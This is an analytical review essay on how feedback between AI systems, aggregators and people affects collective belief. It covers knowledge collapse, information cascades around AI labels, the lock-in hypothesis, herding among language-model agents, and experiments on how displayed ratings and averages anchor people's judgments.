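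An experiment with language models gives some support to splitting up the training data. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. The models then wrote text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again as the next round's training data. For the first few rounds, a single model was best at predicting genuine Wikipedia text because it had the most data. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did best, and when the researchers extended one version to 20 rounds, the best number of models was higher still. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with genuine text in each round slowed the models' decline but did not remove the advantage of having several models.

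The parallel is loose, because the models in this experiment learned from each other's output in every round, whereas local aggregators keep each topic separate. The experiment also involved no people, and its models had at most 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Still, Hodel and West found that larger models and datasets made the decline of a single model worse, so the result may not be limited to small models.

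### How much depends on the assumptions?

Under the model's assumptions, even a learning gap of 0.095 may make the consensus only very slightly less accurate. If all the readings are unbiased and independent, the averages of two large groups will both be close to the truth, so it hardly matters which group has more influence. In a population of 1,000 where individual readings are typically off by 0.2, the plain average would typically be off by 0.0063, the conversation-only consensus by 0.0065, and the consensus with the harmful aggregator by 0.0067.

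The gap matters when the groups differ by more than chance, for instance because each relies on a different newspaper. But then the plain average may be the wrong benchmark. If each newspaper is equally likely to be wrong by a given amount, and that error is large compared with individual noise, the best estimate gives the two groups roughly equal weight, rather than 80 and 20 percent. A platform that favored the minority would then look much better than it does in the paper.

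The model also assumes that each person's reliance never changes. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest letting it vary as a next step, and others have built models in which it does. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann and colleagues (2026) let an AI system's performance determine how much people use it, while the material it generates makes later versions worse. Heavy use can make sense for each person and still leave everybody worse off. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) examines a similar problem, that copying from AI may take little effort but bring a population no lasting benefit. It describes earlier work in which the benefit returns when people relearn something for themselves after a copied answer fails.

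People will rely less on a misleading aggregator only if they notice that it is wrong. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, nobody ever learns the true value and everyone ends up agreeing with the aggregator, so users would have no obvious reason to rely on it less. The assumption that reliance stays fixed is probably more realistic for questions that are never settled than for weather forecasts or restaurant tips.

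The assumption that no evidence arrives after the start matters more for the result about speed. A slow aggregator does well because its first output is the only one that conversation has not distorted. If the fact changed, or people kept making new observations, the slow aggregator would keep repeating old information. A realistic platform would have to balance the risk of distortion against the risk of outdated information, and the threshold theorem covers only distortion.

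Someone also has to gather new evidence. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, presents a separate model in which shared knowledge depends on people making an effort to learn. Accurate personal advice from AI improves their current decisions but weakens their incentive to make that effort. If people reduce their effort readily enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Better pooling of what people have learned always raises welfare in this model. This result is much more favorable to aggregation than the theorem about global aggregators, but the model pools fresh human knowledge rather than beliefs the aggregator has already influenced.

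### When everyone sees the same AI judgment

In the averaging model, an aggregator does damage by giving some people's readings too much weight. A single AI judgment that everybody sees can also do damage by being wrong. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study labels that tell social media users whether an AI system considers a news story true. Users judge the story one after another. Each has a private impression and sees the AI's label and earlier users' judgments. These judgments influence later users but don't change the label, so the feedback loop is only partial.

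Suppose private impressions are independent and right 70 percent of the time, and users know how accurate every source is. If the AI is right at least 70 percent of the time, the first user follows its label whatever their own impression was. The second user therefore learns nothing from the first user's judgment and also follows the label, as does everyone after them. Lu and colleagues call this condition on the AI's accuracy the Gateway. When it is met, the crowd is right exactly when the AI is right.

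If the AI is less accurate than an impression, early users follow their own impressions. One impression that agrees with the label is enough to start a *cascade*, in which all later users make the same judgment regardless of what they privately think. It takes two more disagreeing impressions than agreeing ones to start a cascade the other way. If P is the chance that a correct label prevails and r is the accuracy of an impression, then

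P = r + (1 − r)rP, so P = r/(1 − r + r²).

The first term covers the case where the first user's impression agrees with the label. The second covers the case where the first impression disagrees and the next one agrees, which returns the process to its start. With r = 0.7, a correct label prevails 89 percent of the time, and the crowd overturns a wrong one 62 percent of the time. Above the Gateway, a correct label always prevails and the crowd never overturns a wrong one.

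A more accurate AI can make the crowd less accurate. With an AI that is right 69 percent of the time, the crowd is right about 80 percent of the time. If the AI improves to 75 percent, users stop using their own impressions, and the crowd's accuracy falls to 75 percent. Following the AI from the start is the better policy only once the AI is right about 84.5 percent of the time. Whether users set aside their own impressions depends on how accurate they believe the AI is, so trusting a weak AI too much can leave the crowd less accurate than it would be with no label.

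Lu and colleagues compared the model with an earlier experiment, which contained 480 sequences of 11 people judging news stories. The AI was right 75 percent of the time and people's own impressions about 51.5 percent, so participants who knew this should always have followed the AI's label, but they didn't. On average, participants who recorded an impression before seeing the label gave the label about half as much weight as that impression, though as much as three or four earlier judgments by other people. When participants saw the label first, they gave it as much weight as about six earlier judgments. A statistical model that sorted participants into types put about 20 percent in a group that gave the label at least as much weight as their own impression.

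These participants would have done better by trusting the AI more. When individual impressions are right 51.5 percent of the time, the formulas imply that a crowd relying mainly on them, with some help from the label, would be right only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the AI. The experiment supports the claim that people treat a shared label as a strong signal, but it can't show that preserving private impressions is valuable, because these impressions contained so little information.

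In simulations where users had more accurate impressions, Lu and colleagues gave each user a separate AI prediction with independent errors. This worked better than any adjustment to a single label. When the single label was wrong, crowds that trusted a strong AI too much never corrected it. With separate predictions, they reached the truth in about 97 percent of those cases. In a mixed crowd, where 60 percent gave the AI too little weight and 40 percent too much, accuracy rose from 85 to 99 percent with a strong AI and from 77 to 88 percent with a weak one. Another proposal was to call in an expert whenever a cascade formed slowly, because a slow cascade often means that people's impressions contradict the label. This failed when users trusted the AI too much, because cascades formed at once and the expert was never called.

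Separate AI predictions help because they make different mistakes, which later users can average out, whereas local aggregators help because each learns from people who know its subject. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) makes the more general point that a wrong figure in a shared feed gives many people the same error, so their errors no longer cancel.

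Real AI systems may make the same mistakes even when different companies build them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation arises because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. But averaging the forecasts still doesn't cancel errors like these.

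*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much such correlation reduces the effective number of votes. If the votes of n voters have a correlation of γ, their vote share varies as much as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. If separate AI predictions were correlated at 0.77, the 60 predictions in the simulations would be equivalent, by this measure, to about 1.3 independent ones. A large group can still find the truth despite correlation, unless a shared mistake can make most of the group wrong at once, as a shared wrong label can.

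To look for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, Spiro also compared Metaculus's community predictions on 179 questions before and after the release of ChatGPT. The predictions had moved toward the answers the models would have produced, but no more than one would expect if both were moving toward the right answer. The test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

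## Can the feedback make a population confident of something false?

The averaging models represent a person's opinion as a single number, but not how sure the person is of it. Qiu and colleagues also model confidence. Their *lock-in hypothesis* is that people and a chatbot that learn from each other will eventually settle on false beliefs and hold them so confidently that later evidence hardly matters. They offer a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations in support.

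### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose someone counts the crowd at a rally and gets 5,000, give or take 1,000. A chatbot learns this estimate and its margin, and later repeats both to the same person. If that person mistakes the answer for a second, independent count, they will reason that two matching counts justify a margin of about 700. The chatbot then learns and repeats the narrower margin. The person combines it with their original count again and gets a margin of about 580. By the hundredth report, the estimate is still 5,000 but the margin has shrunk to 100, even though nobody has counted the crowd again.

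This is double counting by users. Qiu and colleagues argue that developers make a matching mistake when they train on people's preferences as if the chatbot had not already influenced them.

The formal model has N − 1 people and one AI, all trying to estimate the same fixed quantity. In every round each of them, the AI included, makes a new measurement with its own random error. Everyone keeps a private estimate, which is the plain average of their own measurements, and a combined belief, which also includes what they have heard. A belief's *precision* is one divided by the square of its margin of error, and the precisions of independent reports add up. The combined beliefs follow two rules:

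person's precision = own evidence + τ₂ × (the AI's precision last round)

AI's precision = own evidence + τ₁ × (the sum of everyone's precision last round).

The estimates combine in the same proportions. τ₂ is people's trust in the AI, and τ₁ is the AI's trust in each person. A trust of 1 means taking a report at its stated precision, and a trust of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as precise as stated.

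### The threshold

A unit of precision that one person reports adds τ₁ to the AI's precision. The AI passes τ₂ times that amount back to each of the N − 1 people, so every trip around the loop multiplies old evidence by (N − 1)τ₁τ₂. The critical value is

(N − 1)τ₁τ₂ = 1.

The echoes of any measurement die away if the product is below 1. If it is above 1, they grow exponentially, and those of the oldest measurements have had the longest time to grow. Qiu and colleagues prove that people's combined beliefs approach the truth if the product is at most 1, and have zero probability of doing so if it is larger.

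(The theorem as printed contains the symbol for the private estimates. Those are averages of independent measurements, so they approach the truth no matter how much anyone trusts the AI. The proof concerns the combined beliefs, and the result makes sense only for them.)

With 100 people and one AI, N is 101, and a trust of 0.1 in each direction gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly the threshold. In the paper's numerical runs at this threshold, beliefs still move toward the truth, but people become overconfident. With any more trust, the population locks in. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, since it is met if people and the AI discount each other's beliefs by less than a factor of ten. They concede in a footnote that trust in each member tends to shrink as a group grows.

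τ₁ would have to shrink a great deal for lock-in to become unlikely in a large population, but this would happen naturally if the AI averaged its users' reports instead of adding up their precision. τ₁ would then be 1/(N − 1), and the threshold would be τ₂ = 1 however many users there were, so lock-in would require people to treat the AI as more reliable than it claimed to be. Giving each person a separate chatbot also makes lock-in harder, although Qiu and colleagues say that personalization merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. With N = 2, their own formula requires trust above 1 in both directions, or very high trust in one.

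### How false is the false belief?

The theorem shows only that the final belief isn't exactly right, but the equations also determine how wrong it will typically be. The table assumes 100 people, equal trust in both directions, and measurements that are typically off by 1.

| (N − 1)τ₁τ₂ | Actual error, round 200 | Error people report, round 200 | Actual error, round 1,000 | Error people report, round 1,000 |
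|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 1.0 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 1.1 | 0.020 | 0.0005 | 0.020 | less than a billionth |

In the last row, the population has stopped learning and is absurdly confident. But its final belief is off by only a fiftieth of the error in a single measurement. Someone who ignored the AI and averaged their own measurements would need about 2,500 rounds to do better. More trust makes the result worse, though not disastrous. With complete trust in both directions, people's beliefs alternate between two values, one typically off by 0.10 and the other by 0.33. The second is much less accurate because a third of its weight falls on the AI's first measurement.

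Lock-in to a false belief is less of a danger than it sounds when the fact is fixed and people's measurements are honest and independent. The danger is greater when early evidence is misleading in a way that later evidence would correct, or when the fact itself changes. Suppose the true value shifts after round 100. In the bottom row, all the measurements people make after that, however many, will together have less than 1 percent of the weight in what they believe. With a product of 1 or less, their beliefs would eventually catch up with the new value.

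The model allows trust to vary over time, and Qiu and colleagues prove a similar result for trust that changes slowly, as long as the product stays above 1 by some fixed margin. A population that learned to distrust the AI could therefore escape. Qiu and colleagues leave open how the loop would interact with forces the model omits, such as fact-checking and abilities that an AI acquires without learning from people.

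A related model concerns values, which have no true answer but may suit a society's circumstances more or less well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give every person an assistant that keeps a running picture of that person's values and pulls them toward it. The picture is always slightly out of date. Circumstances meanwhile drift at some speed v, and people adapt to them at a rate w. If β is the strength of the assistant's pull and ρ its persistence, as in the averaging models, and people ignore each other, their values trail behind their circumstances by

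(v/w) × (1 + β/(1 − ρ)).

With β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the lag is six times what it would be without the assistant. The lag is temporary, and an assistant that updates faster shortens it. But users may not notice it, because in this model they trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are wrong. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment should adapt over time. Their evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, with no human subjects.

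### A simulation with language-model agents

Qiu and colleagues tested whether beliefs expressed in words behave similarly by having 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, play the users. Another copy played an authority that supposedly had expertise but drew its views from the group. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court. In each round, a simulated user consulted the authority and restated its belief in fewer than ten words. A larger model then placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

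Opinions became less diverse on all four topics and ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the starting opinions formed two camps and averaged around 0.5, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern in eight runs with different topics and starting distributions.

The averaging models don't predict this. A platform that showed everyone the plain average would have kept two evenly matched and equally reliant camps near the middle. But a language model's summary of a group isn't an arithmetic mean, and the prompt made a mean almost impossible here. The prompt required the authority to choose one existing belief, and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. When the authority and the agents must all pick a side, they will tend to end up on the same one. In the published transcripts, the authority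 also reads only five of the group's beliefs at a time, so which side wins may depend partly on chance.

The simulation has no human subjects, and its topics are matters of opinion, so it can't show convergence on something false. The agents also received no new evidence that might have changed their minds, and Qiu and colleagues want later simulations to include it.

Language models may also lean toward one side, and a simulation of this kind cannot separate that lean from the effect of the feedback. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, developed a way to measure it. They stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. When an agent spoke, a model turned the number into a sentence or two, and the same model, in a separate call, turned the text back into a number for the listeners. The difference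 between the two numbers is the distortion that language introduces. Twenty agents discussed whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads, a question on which no model should have had a prior opinion.

The agents' beliefs started with an average of 0.50. When all of them were pliable, they reached a consensus, but its value depended on the model:

| Model | Consensus of pliable agents |
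|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 |

The two GPT models exaggerated opinions on both sides, so their errors mostly canceled. Llama made every opinion sound more favorable to roads than it was. Claude exaggerated mainly the opinions that already favored roads, so that a belief of 0.35 reached listeners as about 0.24. These errors are small in any single message, but errors in the same direction accumulate, as a constant offset does when a platform adds it to a displayed average. The pliable agents kept only about 3 percent of their original opinion, so a steady misreading of 0.015 is enough to move a consensus by half the scale.

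Agents with stronger anchors absorbed the same distortions. When Akbar and colleagues put stubborn camps at the two extremes and more flexible agents between them, the camps kept disagreeing. Final opinions closely matched Friedkin and Johnsen's theory for all four models, including Llama. The anchoring came from a rule that made agents gradually forget what they had heard, but never their starting opinion. Without forgetting, the accumulated talk outweighed the starting opinions, and the same population reached near-consensus.

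These agents were also simulated, but the result gives a reason to doubt that we can learn much about human users from the extreme endpoints in the Ginsburg run. An agent that uses a language model to revise its whole opinion may be closer to the pliable kind, and its drift may come from how the model processes and generates text.

### Evidence from real conversations

The third part of the case uses messages from real people, collected in WildChat by a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models in return for permission to share the data. The version that Qiu and colleagues analyzed has about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated and had a language model list the concepts in the rest. They arranged more than five million concepts in a tree, with specific ideas as leaves and broad subjects as branches.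 Their main analysis covers the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

They measured diversity by picking two concepts at random and finding the smallest branch that contains both. If |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree and |B| the number in that branch, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of |T|/|B|) / log|T|.

The score is 1 if random pairs have nothing in common except the trunk, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

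If the loop exists, a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, should speed up the loss of diversity. Most other influences on what people talk about change gradually, so Qiu and colleagues looked for sudden changes in the diversity trend on the dates when the website switched versions. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates they could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. Other measures mostly agreed, but the results for the second GPT-3.5 update were ambiguous, and on one measure the trend turned slightly upward at that update.

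The trends over the whole year are less clear. Value-laden concepts became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 and more diverse in conversations with GPT-3.5, though other measures for GPT-3.5 showed both increases and decreases. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the difference for moral and political concepts.

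They also followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, to check whether the changes came only from different people arriving. All six regressions pointed toward less diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The two significant results had p-values of about 0.03, so they would not remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests.

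Even a solid result would not show that the feedback had made people confident of something false. A new version of a chatbot can change what people write because it is better at some tasks, refuses others or has a different style, whether or not it learned anything from its users' beliefs. And people who mention fewer moral concepts haven't necessarily changed their minds about any of them, let alone adopted a false belief. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, say they are not certain why diversity drops, and propose randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

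Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a detailed critique. The closest independent check is *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares a later, larger release of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Its findings weaken the case in two ways. First, WildChat's users resemble Copilot's heaviest users more than its ordinary ones, although Qiu and colleagues describe the dataset as free of self-selection. Second, the Copilot population's habits changed substantially over six months because newcomers behaved differently from the start, while individual users changed very little.

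Hicke and Tomlinson also counted how many kinds of task and subject each person brought to the chatbot over time. The number fell by 10 to 30 percent among Copilot users, probably because they settled into habits. On WildChat, it rose among people with low or moderate activity and showed no significant change among the most active. These results make a general narrowing of individual users look less likely, but they don't refute the lock-in result. The 30 broad subject areas are too coarse to detect a narrowing of moral ideas, and WildChat users are hard to track because the data identify them only by IP address.

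### Telling repeated reports from new ones

The error from double counting would stop growing if one side recognized its own evidence when it came back. For example, if the AI could subtract from each user's report whatever the user had learned from the AI, users would still count their own evidence twice, but the error would not build up from round to round, however much they trusted the AI.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to do something similar. Each training example is a set of reports about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve is open, along with each source's past accuracy. The text states whether each report contains a new observation or repeats an earlier one, and if so, which one. This is enough information to calculate the correct probability exactly.

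Ordinary training gives the model the correct probability for individual examples. Huang and colleagues added penalties that compare related examples. If two sets of reports contain the same observations, the model's answers should match, even if one set has many more repetitions. If both sets then receive the same new observation, both answers should change by the same amount.

After eight relays of a single observation, the log-odds of the Qwen model with ordinary training had drifted by about 1.0, enough to move a probability from 50 to 73 percent. With the added penalties, the drift was about 0.09, or roughly two percentage points. The Phi model improved by a similar factor. A model could also avoid drift by ignoring every report, so a second test compared responses to pairs of reports with the same author and content, one a copy and the other a new measurement. On a scale where 0 is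 no difference in response and 1 is the correct difference, Qwen scored 0.03 with ordinary training and 0.78 with the penalties, and Phi scored 0.07 and 0.77.

They then simulated a loop in which a more confident model led more simulated people to repeat its claims back to it. Over three rounds, the new training reduced the various errors by 65 to 77 percent for Qwen and 79 to 91 percent for Phi. The simulation had no human participants, and a fixed formula set how far the simulated people trusted the model.

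The larger obstacle is that the method requires a record of where each report came from and assumes that the record is correct. People who post an opinion online rarely say they got it from a chatbot, and often may not remember. A company could perhaps keep such records within a single user's conversations, but much of the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe runs through training data without them.

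### Herding among language models

Feedback can also run among AI agents alone, without any people. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested populations of agents built from 13 models, 168,480 agents in all. They copied the design of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent looked at the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents acted independently. Others saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in one condition the titles also appeared in order of popularity.

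A recommendation count can mislead in the same way as the chatbot's answer about the rally, because it looks like a number of separate endorsements even though many of the agents behind it were following earlier ones. For each model, Hashemi and colleagues ran eight separate populations in each of the two conditions with visible counts. The populations favored different songs from one another, and their choices differed from what independent agents had preferred. When titles were listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models.

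By the researchers' measure, language-model agents departed from independent judgment, on average, about nine times as much as people had in the original data when the agents saw only the counts, and four times as much when the order also reflected popularity. Models that reason before answering did better, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure in the second condition. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved back toward the songs that independent listeners preferred. The language models corrected themselves inconsistently, and under the stronger influence the correction averaged close to zero.

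The study recruited no new human subjects, and the comparison with people is loose. The 2006 participants listened to different songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and could sample as many as they liked. When the researchers let agents choose 12 songs instead of four, herding decreased, so the limit of four probably accounts for some of the gap between agents and people. Hashemi and colleagues say that ruling out such explanations would require an experiment in which people do the same task as the agents.

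## Do people actually move toward an average or prediction they are shown?

The models assume that people move some of the way toward the number they see, and the examples so far have simply picked a value for β. Experiments can estimate it without knowing anybody's innate opinion. Suppose an experimenter divides people into two groups at random, and shows one group a high number f_H and the other a low number f_L. Innate opinions should be about the same on average in both groups, so they cancel when one average response is subtracted from the other:

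β̄ = (x̄_H − x̄_L) / (f_H − f_L).

If people differ in how much they rely on the display, this estimate gives their average reliance. It is rough because it assumes that people respond in proportion to how far the display is from their own view.

### Predicted ratings

Some early evidence came from MovieLens, a film-recommendation site. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues had users re-rate films. Some users saw no prediction, while others saw one that the researchers had set equal to the user's old rating or one point above or below it. Users who saw no prediction were fairly consistent, at about 60 percent according to Sami's lecture slides, *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009). Users were more consistent when the prediction matched their old rating. When it was higher or lower, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction.

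These users were partly remembering an opinion, which may be different from forming one. So in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) gave people something new to judge. ("Anchoring" here has its psychological meaning, the pull of a displayed number.) In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Before rating it, most of them saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, presented as coming from a recommender system. Those who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

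In the second experiment, a real recommender predicted how each of 197 people would rate a show they had not seen, and the researchers displayed that prediction either unchanged or moved up or down by 1.5 stars. In the third, 61 people rated 40 jokes next to predictions, most of which the researchers had moved by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. In every comparison below, the high display was three stars above the low one, so the estimate of β̄ is a third of the difference in ratings.

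| Comparison | Difference in average rating | Rough β̄ | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy, prediction before viewing | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Comedy, prediction after viewing | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.32 |
| Comedy, prediction from a system "in early development" | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.08 to 0.24 |
| Real recommender, TV shows | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.30 |
| Real recommender, jokes | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.40 |

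The ranges are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. The last range is too narrow because it was calculated as if the ratings were independent, although each person gave many.

All of these values are far below the average reliance of about 0.9 that Wu and colleagues assumed in their simulations. They are also clearly above zero, apart from the one for the unfinished system. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude from that exception that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is, and they repeat this in the journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013). That is plausible, but the comedy experiment is weak evidence for it. The two estimates, 0.23 and 0.08, differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, so the tentative wording may have made little difference. (The paper also gives a standardized effect of 0.16 for the tentative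 system, while its own means and standard deviations imply about 0.27.)

The joke experiment is the best test of whether people's ratings move in proportion to the change in the prediction they are shown. Ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for each star by which the researchers shifted the prediction, and no participant's responses departed significantly from a straight line. This is some evidence against the model in which people ignore recommendations far from their own opinion. Under that model, with the sensitivity used in the earlier example, a prediction 1.5 stars away should have lost about nine tenths of its influence. But people have little at stake in rating a joke, and they may well be quicker to dismiss a number far from their own opinion on immigration or abortion.

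The anchored rule fits the spread of ratings in the same data less well. If people move a share β of the way toward an accurate prediction, the standard deviation of their ratings around it should be multiplied by 1 − β. Without a displayed prediction, joke ratings differed from the system's prediction with a standard deviation of 1.07 stars. At β = 0.35, showing the prediction should have reduced this to about 0.70, but it fell only to 0.97. One possible explanation is that ratings contain a lot of momentary noise, which people add after taking the display into account. The imperfect consistency of MovieLens users also suggests that ratings are noisy. Whatever the reason, an estimate of β from shifts in the average may overstate how much more alike a display makes people's ratings.

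The comedy data also allow a rough check on whether people who rely more on the displayed number tend to hold different opinions from those who rely less. That correlation is what shifts the long-run average when a platform shows people their true average. On a straight line through the average ratings from people shown 1.5 and 4.5 stars, the rating equals the displayed number at about 3.17. A site that displayed its own average would settle there, very close to the 3.22 average among people who saw no prediction. With about 30 people in each group, though, the data are also compatible with a shift of half a star in either direction.

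### One exposure and many

Participants in these experiments saw one prediction for each item and rated the item soon afterwards. Adomavicius and colleagues ask how far a recommender could pull people by repeatedly giving them biased predictions, but leave the question to future research. The answer depends on how quickly the influence fades.

Suppose a person moves a share β of the way toward a display, and that a share φ of whatever distance separates them from their innate opinion then disappears before the next exposure. If the display stays the same, its long-run weight in the opinion the person expresses is

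β / (β + φ(1 − β)).

A person is anchored, in the sense used here, if the influence vanishes completely between exposures (φ = 1), and unanchored if it never fades (φ = 0). With a measured β of 0.2, the display's long-run weight would be 0.2 if all of the influence fades between exposures, 0.33 if half does, and 0.71 if a tenth does. For the weight to reach 0.9, only about 3 percent could fade.

A single-exposure experiment measures β but not φ, so the low estimates don't refute the assumption of 0.9. The value of φ probably differs greatly between someone who checks a rating once a year and someone who asks a chatbot about politics every day.

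### Averages of other people's estimates

The predictions in those experiments supposedly described the participant's own taste. Online shops also show a crowd's average rating. In *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues point out that earlier research had not examined whether those averages act as anchors. However, psychologists and sociologists had shown people averages of one another's answers to factual questions.

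In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people questions such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. Participants answered each question several times. Between answers, some saw the average of the others' estimates, some saw every individual estimate, and some saw neither.

Lorenz and colleagues found that estimates converged when people had information about one another's estimates, but the group's collective error did not fall. The truth tended to end up near the edge of the range of estimates or outside it, so an outsider consulting the group would have found false agreement. Participants also became more confident as their estimates converged, although they were no more accurate. This rise in confidence is evidence for one part of the lock-in hypothesis, but it came from a brief exchange among people,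 with no chatbot involved.

Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *Enhanced or distorted wisdom of crowds?*, make a stronger claim about the same experiment, that the collective error increased, especially when people saw every estimate. In their model of it, when people see only the average, a force of strength A pulls each opinion toward the displayed average, and a force of strength B pulls it back toward the person's first opinion. Opinions settle with a weight of A/(A + B) on the average, so these are anchored users. For their simulations, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer chose values that correspond to a reliance between 0 and 0.5, but they did not estimate this range from the participants' answers.

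In their simulations, social influence usually makes the group less accurate. This is partly because when people guess large quantities, most guesses are moderate and a few are enormous, so the arithmetic mean lies well above the typical guess. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* found that the first answers to 84 percent of its 32 factual questions were compatible with a lognormal distribution, which has this shape. Researchers therefore often judge a crowd by its geometric mean, which a few huge guesses affect much less.

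Suppose three people guess that the Swiss-Italian border is 300, 600 and 2,400 kilometers long. The arithmetic mean is 1,100 and the geometric mean is 756, which is close to the true length of 734. If all three see the arithmetic mean and move halfway toward it, their guesses become 700, 850 and 1,750. The arithmetic mean is still 1,100, as the formula for equal reliance predicts, but the geometric mean has risen to about 1,014. By that measure, seeing the arithmetic mean has made an accurate crowd inaccurate. If the border were 1,000 kilometers long, the same movement would have brought the geometric mean close to the truth. In one of Mavrodiev and Schweitzer's cases, the simulated crowd starts almost exactly at the truth, so influence can do little except make it less accurate.

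Becker, Brackbill and Centola published an experimental reply in 2017, in which participants also revised numerical estimates after seeing other people's, but in networks of different shapes. According to the summary in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, decentralized groups became more accurate over time, while groups in which a few central people had disproportionate influence were more likely to become less accurate.

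In the averaging models, people who rely least on others' estimates have the most influence. A decentralized group can therefore improve if its better-informed members revise least, because the average moves toward them. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that people with more accurate first estimates did tend to change them less. A platform that shows everyone the same average is decentralized in this sense if it counts everybody equally. It could lose that advantage by training mostly on a vocal minority.

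*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using the same tendency to improve a group's estimate, by relying on the individuals who resist influence. This could only work on questions where resistance reflects knowledge. If the most stubborn people are the most mistaken, the average would move toward their estimates.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four sets of experiments with 2,885 participants. They concluded that whether influence helps depends on the network's shape in combination with how the first estimates are distributed, as the border example would suggest. Experiments that seem to contradict each other may therefore differ mainly in their questions.

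What counts as an improvement also depends on how the guesses will be used. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, players in groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds. Their median individual error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after one round of influence and to 9.8 after another. Individual errors can fall like this even if the group's average gets no better, because people with wild guesses become more accurate by moving toward the middle. The display might therefore suit someone who wants better personal guesses, but it would not suit someone who wants to use the crowd as an independent source.

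### Votes that stick and votes that don't

Laboratory participants know they are being studied. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran their experiment on a working news site, where users vote comments up or down and see the running score. When a user posted a comment, the researchers randomly gave it a false upvote, a false downvote or neither. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that the experiment covered more than 100,000 comments.

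A false upvote on a comment made later users 32 percent more likely to upvote it and raised its final score by 25 percent on average. Aral adds in *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that the bias persisted over five months and that comments given a false upvote were 30 percent more likely to reach a score of 10 or more. The average score on the site was 1.9, so a 25 percent rise is about half a point.

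A false downvote had no such effect. It attracted more downvotes, but it attracted even more upvotes from users who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that the net effect was slightly positive but not statistically significant.

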